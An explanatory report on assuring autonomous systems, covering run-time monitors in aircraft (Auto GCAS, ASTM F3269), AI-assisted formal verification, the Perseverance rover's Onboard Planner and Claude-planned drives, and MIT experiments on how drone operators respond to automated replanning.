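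ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as a worked example, with the pilot in place of the complex function. Pilots are licensed, but they can still become disoriented or lose consciousness, so ASTM classes them as "unassured". The roles were the other way round on the 737 MAX, where pilots were expected to counter errors by the automation.

Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, set out how such a system works:

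1. It measures the aircraft's own motion and the state of the air.
2. It predicts the escape manoeuvres that the aircraft could fly, with the uncertainty in each prediction.
3. It scans the terrain ahead and reduces it to a simplified profile.
4. It works out how close an escape would come to the ground and how much time remains before the escape must begin.
5. When that time runs out, it checks its own data once more and commands the manoeuvre.

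It returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of nearby terrain.

Auto GCAS avoids needless activations mainly by testing whether an escape is still possible and waiting until the last safe moment to intervene. A fighter pilot may have good reasons to fly fast and low towards a ridge, so a system that reacted to every ridge would be useless. Defence Blog reports that Auto GCAS runs in the background without any action from the pilot, who can override it.

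Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes a student pilot who lost control at about 17,000 feet (5,200 m), some 15 seconds from the ground. Auto GCAS began its recovery at 8,760 feet (2,670 m), with the aircraft travelling at 652 knots (about 1,200 km/h). Most blackouts caused by hard manoeuvres last far longer than 15 seconds, so the pilot could not be relied on to recover in time.

The U.S. Air Force reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights, ending in 2010, without a failure. By the 3/r rule, this supports a failure rate below about 1 in 560 activations with 95% confidence, provided the tests resembled real emergencies. That rate is very good for a backup that acts only when the aircraft would otherwise crash, though it would be terrible for a function that had to work continuously. In the latest official count, AFRL credits the system with saving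 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

That count includes successful rescues but not false activations, the main danger in any machine that can take the controls. Fighter Sweep's writer had yet to meet an F-16 pilot who disliked the system. This anecdote is weak evidence that false activations are rare, since pilots would probably complain about a system that often interrupted them.

Other forces want it too. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. In December 2026, Israel's defence ministry was spending tens of millions of dollars to buy it for its F-16s, according to the Israeli news site וואלה's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026). Adding it has taken time in Taiwan. One of Taiwan's upgraded F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, and its military wrote to the head of the US Air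 Force asking for faster work on the system. The United States released new flight software in July, but the two countries were still testing it in October, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

### Why certifying only the monitor might save money

Hook and Skoog trace the ASTM standard to this work on fighters. NASA researchers adapted ground collision avoidance to small drones and added monitors for other hazards. The FAA became interested because the approach seemed to offer a way to certify autonomy, and an ASTM group wrote it up as a standard.

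The appeal of run-time assurance is largely financial. If safety depended on a learned autopilot, engineers would have to certify all of it, which may not be possible. With run-time assurance, they certify four smaller parts instead, and they can improve the autopilot every month because safety doesn't depend on it. ASTM lists lower costs and faster design changes, both during and after initial certification, among the benefits.

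A small monitor is also easier to test. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), if engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. If careful design and analysis have made them 95% confident that it contains no dangerous faults, the same n hours make another 10n hours without failure likely. A test of 10,000 hours without failure could then support the first 100,000 hours in service, and those hours would support the next stage. Engineers can reach that prior confidence for a short program they fully understand, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this is possible for a neural network.

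The saving depends on the monitor's assumptions staying true. If a new planner flies the drone at 20 m/s instead of 15, the threshold must increase from 28.5 m to 47 m, and someone has to approve the change. ASTM says only that upgrades should "minimize" later changes to the certification, so some may still be needed. The Air Force's figure of $65 in aircraft preserved for every dollar spent on Auto GCAS doesn't show whether a monitor lowers certification costs, because it measures the value of preventing crashes.

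Cofer raises a more basic doubt about whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can when the monitor only has to check a boundary on a map, but a monitor that judges whether a runway is clear might need to be almost as capable as the autopilot it monitors.

### What a monitor can miss

Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards, their word for monitors that can step in, but they hold that engineers can assure a guard only if it doesn't use machine learning to perceive or to act. The geofence, the boundary in the drone example, meets this condition because ordinary navigation can locate the drone. A guard for a driverless car usually has to locate pedestrians, and only learned perception gives it a detailed picture of its surroundings. If that picture omits a pedestrian, the guard will allow a path that would hit them.

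Their example of the problem is the Uber test car that killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unspecified object and bicycle, so it never determined where she was going. A guard using the same software would have had no predicted path to check.

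Designers can give the guard simpler sensors, such as a radar connected to the brakes. This avoids machine learning but covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and completely ineffective against side-on collisions at junctions. A simple guard also tends to react late and brake hard. Detecting hazards earlier would require learned perception, which nobody can assure.

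Even a perfect monitor is useful only if the vehicle has a safe backup action. A small drone can hover, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in the road may block a fire engine. Whether an action is safe also depends on the location. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German design for a cargo drone that ends its flight if it breaches a geofence. This is tolerable over the unpopulated land where the drone flies, but would not be over a town. ASTM's rules exclude situations without a safe backup from the coverage and require the aircraft to avoid them, which protects people but limits the use of autonomy.

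ASTM allows a person to be the backup. In one of the standard's examples, a monitor surrounds a learning autopilot, and the pilot can take over if both fail. Test teams for autonomous aircraft have long relied on a safety pilot in the same way. But the designer then has to show that the pilot will recognise the problem in time, which Boeing failed to do for the MAX.

Unforeseen hazards are harder to deal with, because a monitor compares chosen quantities with preset limits. The drone's boundary monitor will not react to a crane inside the boundary. Hook and Skoog use several simple monitors, for terrain, other aircraft, airspace limits and forced landings, but each still addresses a hazard that its designers thought of. Two monitors may trigger different manoeuvres at once, so the system ranks the consequences, putting human life ahead of the aircraft and safety ahead of the mission.

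Bloomfield and Rushby offer several replies to these objections:

- **A guard may not need to recognise the cause.** There are many ways for a car to get into trouble but few things it can do in the last second, essentially braking or swerving. A simple guard might therefore cope with hazards that nobody listed. They attach a condition, which is that engineers must be able to show that it will always choose the right response.
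- **Layers can make crude interventions rare.** A nuclear power station has a control system for normal running, a second system that keeps it within safe limits, and a fully assured shutdown system. A driverless car could copy this with a main AI system, a separate AI system concerned only with safety, and a conventional emergency brake. If the main system mistakes an obstacle for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the second could change lanes before the emergency brake has to act.
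- **Different conditions can have different guards.** Radar and hard braking may suit slow traffic, while a motorway calls for cameras that look further ahead and a guard that adjusts speed. Bloomfield and Rushby call these narrow sets of conditions "micro-ODDs", after the operational design domain. The system would need an assured way to recognise which one it was in, which they think may be simple enough to do without AI.
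- **A system can watch for its own surprise.** If perception software constantly predicts what its sensors will show next, a large error is a sign that it has misunderstood the scene. The car could then slow down or change lanes while it works out why. This is a form of uncertainty assessment by the machine (robots that call a person for help use statistical rules instead). It has a blind spot, though: software that cannot see white trucks against clouds will predict no truck, detect no truck and notice nothing wrong.

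If two layered systems each fail once in 10,000 demands, they will fail together once in 100 million demands only if their failures are independent. A scene that confuses one system may also confuse the other, and no feasible amount of testing can show that the failures are independent.

These replies do more to make autonomy usable than to solve the original safety problem. A second AI layer should reduce emergency stops, but the safety guarantee still comes from the conventional backup, so any gaps in that backup remain. This approach suits an aircraft avoiding the ground or a boundary better than a car in a crowded street, because terrain and boundaries are already mapped.

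### If proof becomes cheap

The cost argument holds only if certifying a large program is expensive. Part of the expense is formal verification, in which engineers write a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification and a second program checks every step. This used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

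Anthropic and the company Theorem have used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted existing tests, which feed a program random inputs, into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program crash. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

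Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models because their mistakes do little harm. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again.

One reason for leaving a function uncertified is weaker now that proofs take less work. ASTM recommends run-time assurance for commercial products that lack aviation paperwork or source code. Such products arrive as compiled programs, and Claude's proofs covered programs in that form. In principle, engineers could now prove useful properties of some of these products directly. But monitors, switches and backups are also conventional software, so certifying them takes less work too. The certified part will probably become larger and more capable, perhaps with several backups where designers previously had the resources for only one.

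A proof covers only what its specification describes. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing the right specification and assumptions. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) that Claude's proofs apply to 239 particular entry points and to a model of the processor and operating system. They show that the programs will not crash on the stated inputs, which is much less than showing that an aircraft will do the right thing. A drone monitor with the wrong braking figure could pass the same kind of proof and still let the drone cross the boundary. A version of MCAS that followed its specification by pushing the nose down whenever its one sensor gave a high reading could also pass. Catching those errors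 requires validation, which depends on knowledge of winds, sensors and pilots.

Faults can also lie in software that a verified program depends on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression program zlib and found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the proof language.

Learned perception remains the largest gap. Bloomfield and Rushby reported in 2024 that methods for proving that small changes in an image will not alter a network's answer had worked only on fairly simple systems. Even a complete proof would not show that the answer was correct, since a network can be consistently wrong. To prove that a network recognises pedestrians, engineers would first need an exact definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody has.

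## The Perseverance rover: moving replanning from Earth to Mars

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) have operated the Perseverance rover since it landed on Mars in February 2021. A radio signal takes about twelve minutes on average to reach the planet, so nobody can take over the controls when something goes wrong. The engineers send instructions for one or more Martian days, or sols, and learn afterwards what happened. For the first two and a half years, they did almost all the replanning by writing a different plan for the next day. In October 2023 they handed part of that work to the Onboard Planner, a program on the rover that can change the timetable without their input.

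### When people fixed every start time

Under the older practice, engineers wrote a "master sequence" that fixed when the rover woke, when each activity began and when the rover slept again. But they could not predict how long activities would take, because driving time depends on the terrain, and imaging time on the light and the scene. *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team running Curiosity, Perseverance's predecessor, handled this by grouping activities into blocks and giving each block some margin, or spare time, in case they overran. Each block ended with a "cleanup", which stopped anything still running before the next block began.

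Most of the margin went unused. Parjan and Gaines report in *In OBP We Trust* that activities on Curiosity used 28% less than their allotment on average. If that figure refers to time, an activity allotted 100 minutes would take 72, leaving the rover awake and idle for the other 28. Even when idle, an awake rover uses more power than its generator supplies.

The figure comes from a study of three campaigns, covering 67 sols, that mainly involved driving and observing from a distance. The study left out drilling, where the waste may have been larger or smaller. It also found a loss that a program that only rearranges activities cannot recover, because the rover still has to wait for people to choose the next ones. On 41% of Curiosity's sols, the team had to plan before the latest data arrived, because Martian and Earth working hours had drifted apart. The team usually avoided driving on those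 sols, since it would then have had to plan the next sol without knowing where the rover was. Gaines and colleagues concluded that these restricted sols and difficult terrain had the most effect on how quickly the three campaigns progressed.

### How the Onboard Planner works

Operators now send a file of activities and conditions instead of a list of start times. Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, and Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, describe what it contains:

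- the expected duration and energy use of each activity
- the time window in which the activity may run
- its priority, and whether it is mandatory or optional
- its dependencies, such as "take these photographs only after the drive"
- limits for the whole plan, including the lowest permitted battery charge and the charge that must remain for the next plan.

The planner schedules the activities in order of priority. For each one, it starts with the permitted window and removes any times that would break a dependency. It then removes times when the activity would push power use or battery charge past a limit, allowing for the energy needed to warm the motors and keep the computer awake. It schedules the activity at one of the remaining times, usually the earliest.

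The planner never goes back to move an activity it has already placed. Computer scientists call this method greedy, and it can miss schedules that a person would spot. Suppose a one-hour survey may run at any time between 10:00 and 14:00, while a one-hour weather measurement must run between 10:00 and 11:00. If the survey has the higher priority, the planner puts it at 10:00, which leaves no room for the measurement. Both would fit if the survey started at 11:00.

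JPL accepted this weakness because the rover's processor runs at 133 MHz and handles about 90 software tasks. Gaines reports that the planner took an average of six seconds to produce a schedule in its first year. Operators can often prevent a bad result because their planning software on Earth uses the same algorithms. If that software drops the measurement from the schedule, they can narrow the survey's window before sending the plan.

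A separate program, the plan controller, carries out the schedule. About once a second, it checks what can start:

- If the rover is idle and a later activity is ready, the controller pulls it forward.
- If an activity is due but not ready, perhaps because a motor is still cold, the controller pushes it back.
- If the delay grows too long, the controller vetoes the activity and the planner looks for another slot.

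These small adjustments save the rover from computing a new schedule. According to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), the planner runs only when a new plan starts, the rover wakes up, an activity fails, is vetoed or is cut short, an activity ends well before or after its scheduled time, or a timer goes off. The timer goes off every hour while the rover is awake. Replanning too often also has drawbacks when people do it, which researchers have studied in drone operators.

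In the terms used for the delivery robot, the machine assesses the uncertainty and replans, but only within narrow limits. It compares durations, temperatures and battery charge with what the plan predicted. It cannot judge whether a rock deserves a closer look or whether yesterday's goal still makes sense. People still choose the activities, while the planner schedules them and determines whether the optional ones fit.

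### A drive that ends early

In a hypothetical example, the rover's motors warm up in 40 minutes instead of the expected 60, and its morning drive takes 90 minutes instead of 120. The rover must then photograph its new surroundings. Scientists would also like a 20-minute film of dust devils, if there is enough energy.

| Activity | Fixed start times | With the Onboard Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Warm the motors | 10:00–10:40, then wait | 10:00–10:40 |
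| Drive | 11:00–12:30, then wait | 10:40–12:10 |
| Photograph the surroundings | 13:00–13:30 | 12:10–12:40 |
| Film dust devils (optional) | Left out | 12:40–13:00 |
| Sleep | From 13:30 | From 13:00 |

At 10:40 the controller finds that the motors are warm, the drive's window is open and the battery has enough charge, so it starts the drive 20 minutes early. When the drive ends at 12:10, the controller can immediately move the photographs earlier. The early finish also triggers the planner, which reads the actual battery charge and builds a new schedule. It schedules the mandatory photographs first, then adds the film because it fits. The rover uses 20 of the 50 minutes it would have spent waiting for the film and sleeps for the other 30.

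A drive can also end early because it fails. Operators decide in advance what should happen then by choosing one of three conditions for the photographs.

| Condition on the photographs | Drive succeeds | Drive fails or is cut short | Drive never gets a slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive completed with success | Taken | Not taken | Not taken |
| Drive finished | Taken | Taken | Not taken |
| Drive finished or not scheduled | Taken | Taken | Taken |

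The last condition prevents one lost activity from causing the loss of every later one. It also prevents the rover from taking the photographs before a drive that hasn't happened yet. When the rover appears to replan on Mars, it is therefore often using the result of the drive to apply a choice that someone already made on Earth.

Older layers of protection also limit the planner. It starts the same command sequences that engineers used before, and it cannot change the rover's scheduled radio contacts with Earth. Monitors for power, temperature and software faults can still stop an activity, as they would after a human error. This resembles run-time assurance in aircraft, with the large difference that JPL also certified the planner instead of relying only on these protections.

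### Verifying a program that changes its own schedule

The difficulty was the number of ways a day could go. The planner revises its schedule about 16 times per sol. If each revision had only two possible outcomes, one sol would have 2^16, or 65,536, possible histories, and a three-sol plan would have about 281 trillion.

JPL's engineers therefore tested one capability at a time, such as heating, dependencies or waking up. Parjan and Gaines report that the campaign for the first release covered 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests, which they call verification activities. In one test, an engineer deliberately made an activity fail. As intended, the activity that depended on its success dropped out of the schedule, and two later ones still ran. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) gives a later tally of 35 verification activities, 182 test cases and 139 requirements and guidance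 items passed.

Most tests ran in a simulator several times faster than real time. Others used a copy of the flight computer or a nearly identical rover on Earth. The campaign found 57 anomalies, and many of the critical ones involved heating. Engineers fixed some anomalies in the software and handled others with new rules that restricted what operators could do.

The testers also replayed plans that Perseverance had already carried out. JPL had wanted the planner in use within 90 days of landing but missed that target by more than two years, so the testers had hundreds of real plans to work with, including real temperatures and durations. Reich and Chien say this let them drop formal Monte Carlo testing, which runs a simulation many times with randomly varied conditions. They add that it would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing. Replays are a limited test, though,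 because engineers wrote those plans for fixed start times, and operators may write different plans once they can leave the timing to the rover.

#### Features that were not worth verifying

The work of verification also shaped the design. The planner takes time to compute a schedule, so it must leave a short gap at the beginning in which it places nothing new. JPL's researchers built a model that predicted how long each computation would take, which would have allowed a shorter gap when the problem was easy. They judged that the gain did not justify the added complexity and verification, and used a fixed gap on the rover. The controller recovers some of the lost time by starting activities earlier than scheduled.

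*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists other features that are in the software but that JPL never switched on. They include preferred start times, pausing an activity for a radio pass, and optimising the amount of data stored. The reasons varied, but in each case the benefit did not outweigh the combined effort of verification, new operating procedures and system tests.

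#### Trials and training

Between May and July 2023, the team tested the planner on Mars in three steps. In the first, it controlled the rover for about half an hour, using dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added scheduled radio contacts, sleep and heating. In the third, it ran the rover for a whole sol with real work. The team then rehearsed with the copy on Earth in August. More than 150 staff took a seven-session course, and an expert on the planner sat in on daily operations for about six months.

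The team agreed beforehand on when it would go back to the old method. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the criteria, which included planning shifts that were still too long and too many workarounds. The strictest criterion was for heating, where even slightly odd behavior would probably have made the team go back. The first release also kept activities in their original order and let only their timing stretch or shrink. Reordering and optional activities came later.

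The planner was certified at design time, but people still check each day's plan before sending it to the rover. Engineers once considered simulating every way a sol might unfold. They settled for simulating the most likely one. If the sol unfolds differently, the rover handles the deviation, and engineers rely on the time windows, dependencies and fault protection to contain it.

### What JPL reports after two years

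By 25 September 2025, according to Chien, the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols, running 10,688 scheduling cycles and completing 11,864 activities that people had requested. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports over 400 plans, 700 sols and 12,000 activities by December 2025. No anomaly has forced the team back to fixed start times. The team has used them only for planned interruptions, such as software updates and the weeks when the Sun blocks communication, and for recovery from safe mode, the rover's protective shutdown.

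Moffi and colleagues credit the planner with nearly 800 metres of extra driving in roughly its first year, including up to 75 extra metres on a single drive. When two attempts to collect rock samples failed in autumn 2023, the planner switched the rover off early and saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40% of the battery's charge, so the team could try again on the next sol instead of using it to recharge.

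In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the planned work. This success rate suggests that the forecasts made on Earth are still too cautious. Operators mark an activity as optional partly because their energy model predicts too little energy for it, so if nearly all such activities run, the model is underestimating the energy available. Hazelrig and colleagues acknowledge this bias and describe optional activities as a way around it. They also say that the mission still uses three power models whose predictions differ.

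All these figures come from the people who built or operate the planner, and nobody ran a second rover on the old method for comparison. The claim that no anomaly forced a return is the easiest to trust, since a return would have been hard to miss. The 800-metre figure depends on an estimate of how far the rover would have driven otherwise.

The planner has also lost work that a fixed schedule might have kept. Gaines counted five anomaly reports involving flaws in the planner's software during its first year, and two of them involved a lost activity. A more persistent problem is that heating takes longer when the rover is colder than predicted, so an activity with a narrow window can miss it. JPL's planning software now adds a dummy activity 20 minutes before any heated activity with less than 15 minutes of flexibility, which wakes the rover and starts the heaters sooner. This uses extra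 energy and so brings back a little of the old margin, but only where a delay would do harm.

Surprises of this kind are hard on operators. Hazelrig and colleagues write that hidden workarounds in the heating software can make the rover seem to disobey the laws of physics, and that experienced staff put up with the resulting helplessness only because the benefits are large. It helps that operators can reconstruct what happened, because the rover records its schedules and a diagnostic tool on Earth can rerun the same code from the same starting conditions and show each step. JPL can therefore account well for the planner's choices, but only after the event.

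The planner has reduced human labour only modestly. Planning one sol took just under six hours on average in early 2025, an hour less than when the planner entered service but still above the mission's original goal of five hours.

### Self-driving, and the limits people set for it

The Onboard Planner decides when a drive starts, but other software steers. Human route planners mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and draw zones the rover must avoid. Between waypoints, a program called AutoNav maps the ground from camera images and steers around obstacles.

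Maimone, Verma and colleagues say in *Roving on the Edge* that Perseverance has done over 90% of its driving autonomously, but their breakdown by driving mode gives a lower share. Of the roughly 42 km it had driven by December 2025, the rover covered 75% in the mode that avoids obstacles by itself and 23% in a mode that simply follows the path sent from Earth. Both 90% and 75% are far above the share for the early version of AutoNav on the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which was about 5% according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). NASA (2026) reports that Perseverance passed Opportunity's distance record on 11 October 2026. Perseverance took five and a half years to cover the distance that Opportunity covered in almost 15.

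AutoNav has its own operational design domain, and the rover eventually reached terrain outside it. At landing, JPL barred AutoNav from slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on a test rover's poor performance in pure sand. The limit made little difference on the flat crater floor, but for two months in spring 2024 the ground was too steep or rocky for any self-driving. Engineers used simulations to justify a higher limit and wrote new software, which reached the rover in August 2025. They had to leave some of its new features switched off because several wheel motors had been taken from the test rover on Earth for endurance tests, so it could not complete the driving trials.

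On another occasion the rover's uncertainty assessment was too strict for the conditions. Perseverance tracks features in camera images to measure its progress and detect wheel slip. This had succeeded 99.83% of the time, but on one bland 75-metre stretch in late 2024 there was almost nothing to track, and the rover stopped on two drives. For the next drive, engineers switched off the usual protection and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. The rover had correctly detected that it could not tell how far it had moved, but the engineers could decide that this was acceptable because they also knew that the ground was firm and that the rover was designed to free itself even after 20 metres of wheel movement without progress.

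Errors in the rover's estimated position accumulate as it drives, so longer drives require better knowledge of its position. In February 2026 Perseverance located itself by matching its own images with a map made from orbit, using a commercial processor with faulty memory. To guard against wrong answers, the software repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree to within about 10 centimetres. In the first full trial, one attempt failed and the next two matched. JPL hopes this will allow drives of a kilometre or more in a single plan.

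### Two drives planned by Claude

In December 2025, JPL tried having Anthropic's AI model Claude plan the rover's route by choosing the waypoints for two drives (JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous path. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

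Claude did its planning on Earth before the drives. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that engineers first gave it data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language. Engineers ran the commands through their everyday simulation, checking more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route themselves. During the drives, AutoNav could still steer the rover around obstacles between waypoints.

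| Arrangement | Who drafts the plan | Who checks it before it is sent | What can change on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed start times | People | People, with software | Activities can stop early or be cut off |
| Onboard Planner | People choose activities and limits | People, with a simulation of the likeliest case | The planner changes timing and adds optional work |
| December 2025 drives | Claude chooses the waypoints | People, with a simulation | AutoNav adjusts the path between waypoints |

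The engineers made only minor changes. In one, they divided the route more finely through a narrow corridor, because photographs from the ground, which Claude had not seen, gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides. Spirit drove into a patch of sand in 2009 and never got out. A reviewer with only Claude's images could easily have missed the same detail, so the check was useful partly because the engineers had different information. Because they changed the route, JPL's statement that the AI created a route without input from human planners describes the draft better than the route the rover drove.

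The two successful drives show that a general-purpose model can produce a route that experts will accept after small corrections. The engineers estimate that this could halve route-planning time, though Anthropic, which reports the estimate, has an interest in it. Two drives are too few to establish a failure rate. By the 3/r rule, they would not even rule out a failure rate of one in two.

The saving would be welcome because 25 people left the team that plans the rover's driving and arm movements between September 2024 and December 2025, and JPL could replace only 40% of them because of budget cuts. But if Claude drafts more routes, the remaining planners will spend more of their time checking drafts, and they will need enough experience of planning routes themselves to notice errors.

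## One operator, several drones: experiments on who replans and how often

Perseverance's Onboard Planner changes the rover's timetable without human approval because people on Earth are too far away to approve each change. Drone operators are usually in radio contact, so software can propose a new plan and wait for their approval. Mary Cummings, Andrew Clare and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a series of experiments in which one person supervised several vehicles this way. They wanted to know how often the software should propose a new plan and what happens when operators disregard it.

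### How the person and the scheduler shared the work

The experiments used a simulator called OPS-USERS. Participants directed a team of uncrewed vehicles that searched an area for hidden targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. In the version that Clare (2013) describes in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, the team had two search drones, a boat and an armed drone.

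The vehicles steered themselves and could swap tasks without the operator's approval. A scheduling algorithm produced new plans within seconds. The operator identified each target, approved every weapon launch, marked places to search, answered text messages and decided which tasks the team should work on.

When the scheduler found a better plan, a button turned green and an alert sounded. Pressing the button opened a screen that compared the current schedule with the proposed one. The operator could accept the proposal, reject it, or try to force in a task the scheduler had left out and see what the team would have to give up. The operator could also ask for a new plan at any time, but could not assign a particular vehicle to a particular task. If the operator ignored the alert, the vehicles carried on with the last approved plan.

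Clare calls such schedulers "brittle" because they account for only the factors their designers thought important. A scheduler can detect that another plan scores higher on those factors, but it cannot detect that the factors no longer match the mission. The operator therefore had to assess that uncertainty, while the operator and the scheduler shared the replanning.

### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

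In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) compared scheduler alerts at intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds. The scheduler could have offered plans almost continuously, but the experimenters limited how often it did so, and participants could not change the interval. More frequent alerts raised participants' workload and worsened the team's performance.

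Part of the reason is that frequent prompts take up more of the operator's time. If comparing two schedules takes 10 seconds, prompts every 30 seconds use up a third of that time, compared with 22% at 45 seconds and 8% at 120 seconds. The operator also gains less from each comparison, because little will have changed in half a minute and the vehicles have already made small repairs themselves.

Participants who considered new plans when the scheduler suggested it performed better and had a lower workload than those who ignored its timing. Some of those who ignored it made rapid replans of their own, which made them busier and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. People with video-game experience tended to cooperate more with the scheduler, while those with negative attitudes towards drones tended to perform poorly. About 35% of participants said the planner frustrated them.

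This comparison does not prove that following the scheduler's timing caused the better results. The experimenters assigned the prompt rates, but participants chose whether to comply. A participant who was already losing track of the mission might have replanned repeatedly to try to recover.

#### Letting people set the interval

At least a third of the operators had ignored the preset timing, so Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) next let people choose it, in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*. Their 29 participants, aged 18 to 31, each flew three 15-minute missions, one starting at each of the three intervals. A dial let them change the interval to anything from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off.

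| Starting interval | People who never changed it | Average interval during the mission | Median interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 65 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 102 seconds | 93 seconds |

People used the dial in 62% of missions, but the starting value still influenced both where they left it and the mission results. Participants who started at 30 seconds found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time, while those who started at 45 seconds destroyed the most hostile targets. The share of the area that the vehicles searched did not differ significantly.

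Busy time cannot explain why the missions that started with rapid prompts went worse. Shorter intervals had made people busier in the earlier experiment, but with the dial, they were about equally busy whatever the starting interval. On average, they also opened the comparison screen about equally often.

Interruption is a plausible cause, because an alert can break someone's concentration on a camera image even if they don't press the button. The experimenters counted a person as busy while replanning, identifying targets, answering messages or doing similar tasks, so the seconds spent finding their place again did not count. The dial seems to have solved the workload problem but not the problem of interruption, and it did not improve performance overall.

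#### When frequent replanning helps

Clare reports a harder experiment, in which 31 operators each flew two 10-minute missions. The missions had 20 targets, twice as many as in a comparison study, and the vehicles moved five times as fast. With prompts to replan every 30 seconds, operators were busy more than 70% of the time for almost the whole mission. With prompts every 45 seconds, they were mostly at or below that level. The extra replanning did not significantly improve performance.

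In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators change the scheduler's goals, for example by giving searching more weight than tracking. Thirty participants each flew two 20-minute missions. An alert sounded only when a new plan scored at least 5% better than the current one, not at fixed intervals. Being able to change the goals improved participants' awareness of the situation and left them more spare attention, but it made no significant difference to mission performance.

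Clare later compared the 11 missions that covered the most ground with the 26 that covered the least. Operators in the best missions replanned more often, but they spent less time on each plan and created more search tasks. A new search task reaches the vehicles only after a replan, so these operators had a reason to replan. They were not significantly busier than the others.

These results suggest that prompts should depend on how much a new plan would help rather than come on a fixed schedule, but none of the experiments compared the two methods directly.

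### Trust in the scheduler

The operators in the best missions were also less satisfied with the scheduler's plans. Clare suspected that they had recognised its weaknesses early and compensated for them. Its search method was known to be good but not optimal, so people who trusted it completely would miss chances to improve the plans.

Clare tested the idea on 48 students and researchers at MIT, each of whom flew two 20-minute missions. After training, one group read favourable comments about the scheduler, a second read unfavourable ones, and a third read nothing. Participants rated their trust in the scheduler from 1 to 7 every two minutes during the missions. A computer model that he had built from earlier experiments predicted that the vehicles would search 68.6% of the area for the group that read unfavourable comments, 62.7% for the group that read none and 60.3% for the group that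 read favourable ones.

The favourable comments raised trust by about 14% compared with the group that read nothing. The unfavourable comments did not lower it significantly, and by the end of the experiment the three groups no longer differed in trust. The groups also did not differ significantly in the area they searched, so the model's prediction did not hold for the participants as a whole.

Unfavourable comments worked better for the 18 people who played video games at least once a week. Those who had read them covered 66.0% of the area, compared with 59.6% for those who had read favourable ones. They also replanned more often and created more search tasks. Clare thought that frequent gamers might tend to trust automation too much, which would explain why a warning helped them. But the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086), and each group contained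 only five to seven gamers. The idea is reasonable to test in a larger study, but the evidence is too weak to guide how operators are selected or trained.

Encouraging distrust may also have led to errors and slower responses. In 14 missions, participants mistakenly destroyed a target that was friendly or that their orders did not yet allow them to attack. Eleven of those missions were in the group that had read unfavourable comments. That group also took 61% longer than the group that had read favourable comments to answer a question sent in the fifth minute. Clare favours the explanation that they had less attention to spare and missed or misread their instructions.

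To measure what people contributed, Clare compared them with an "obedient human" baseline, a mission without active human guidance. The baseline covered 56.2% of the area. Real participants averaged 63.0%, and the best reached 85.0%. In 16 of the 96 missions, however, they did worse than the baseline. People improved coverage on average, but a designer could not assume that a given operator would help in a given mission.

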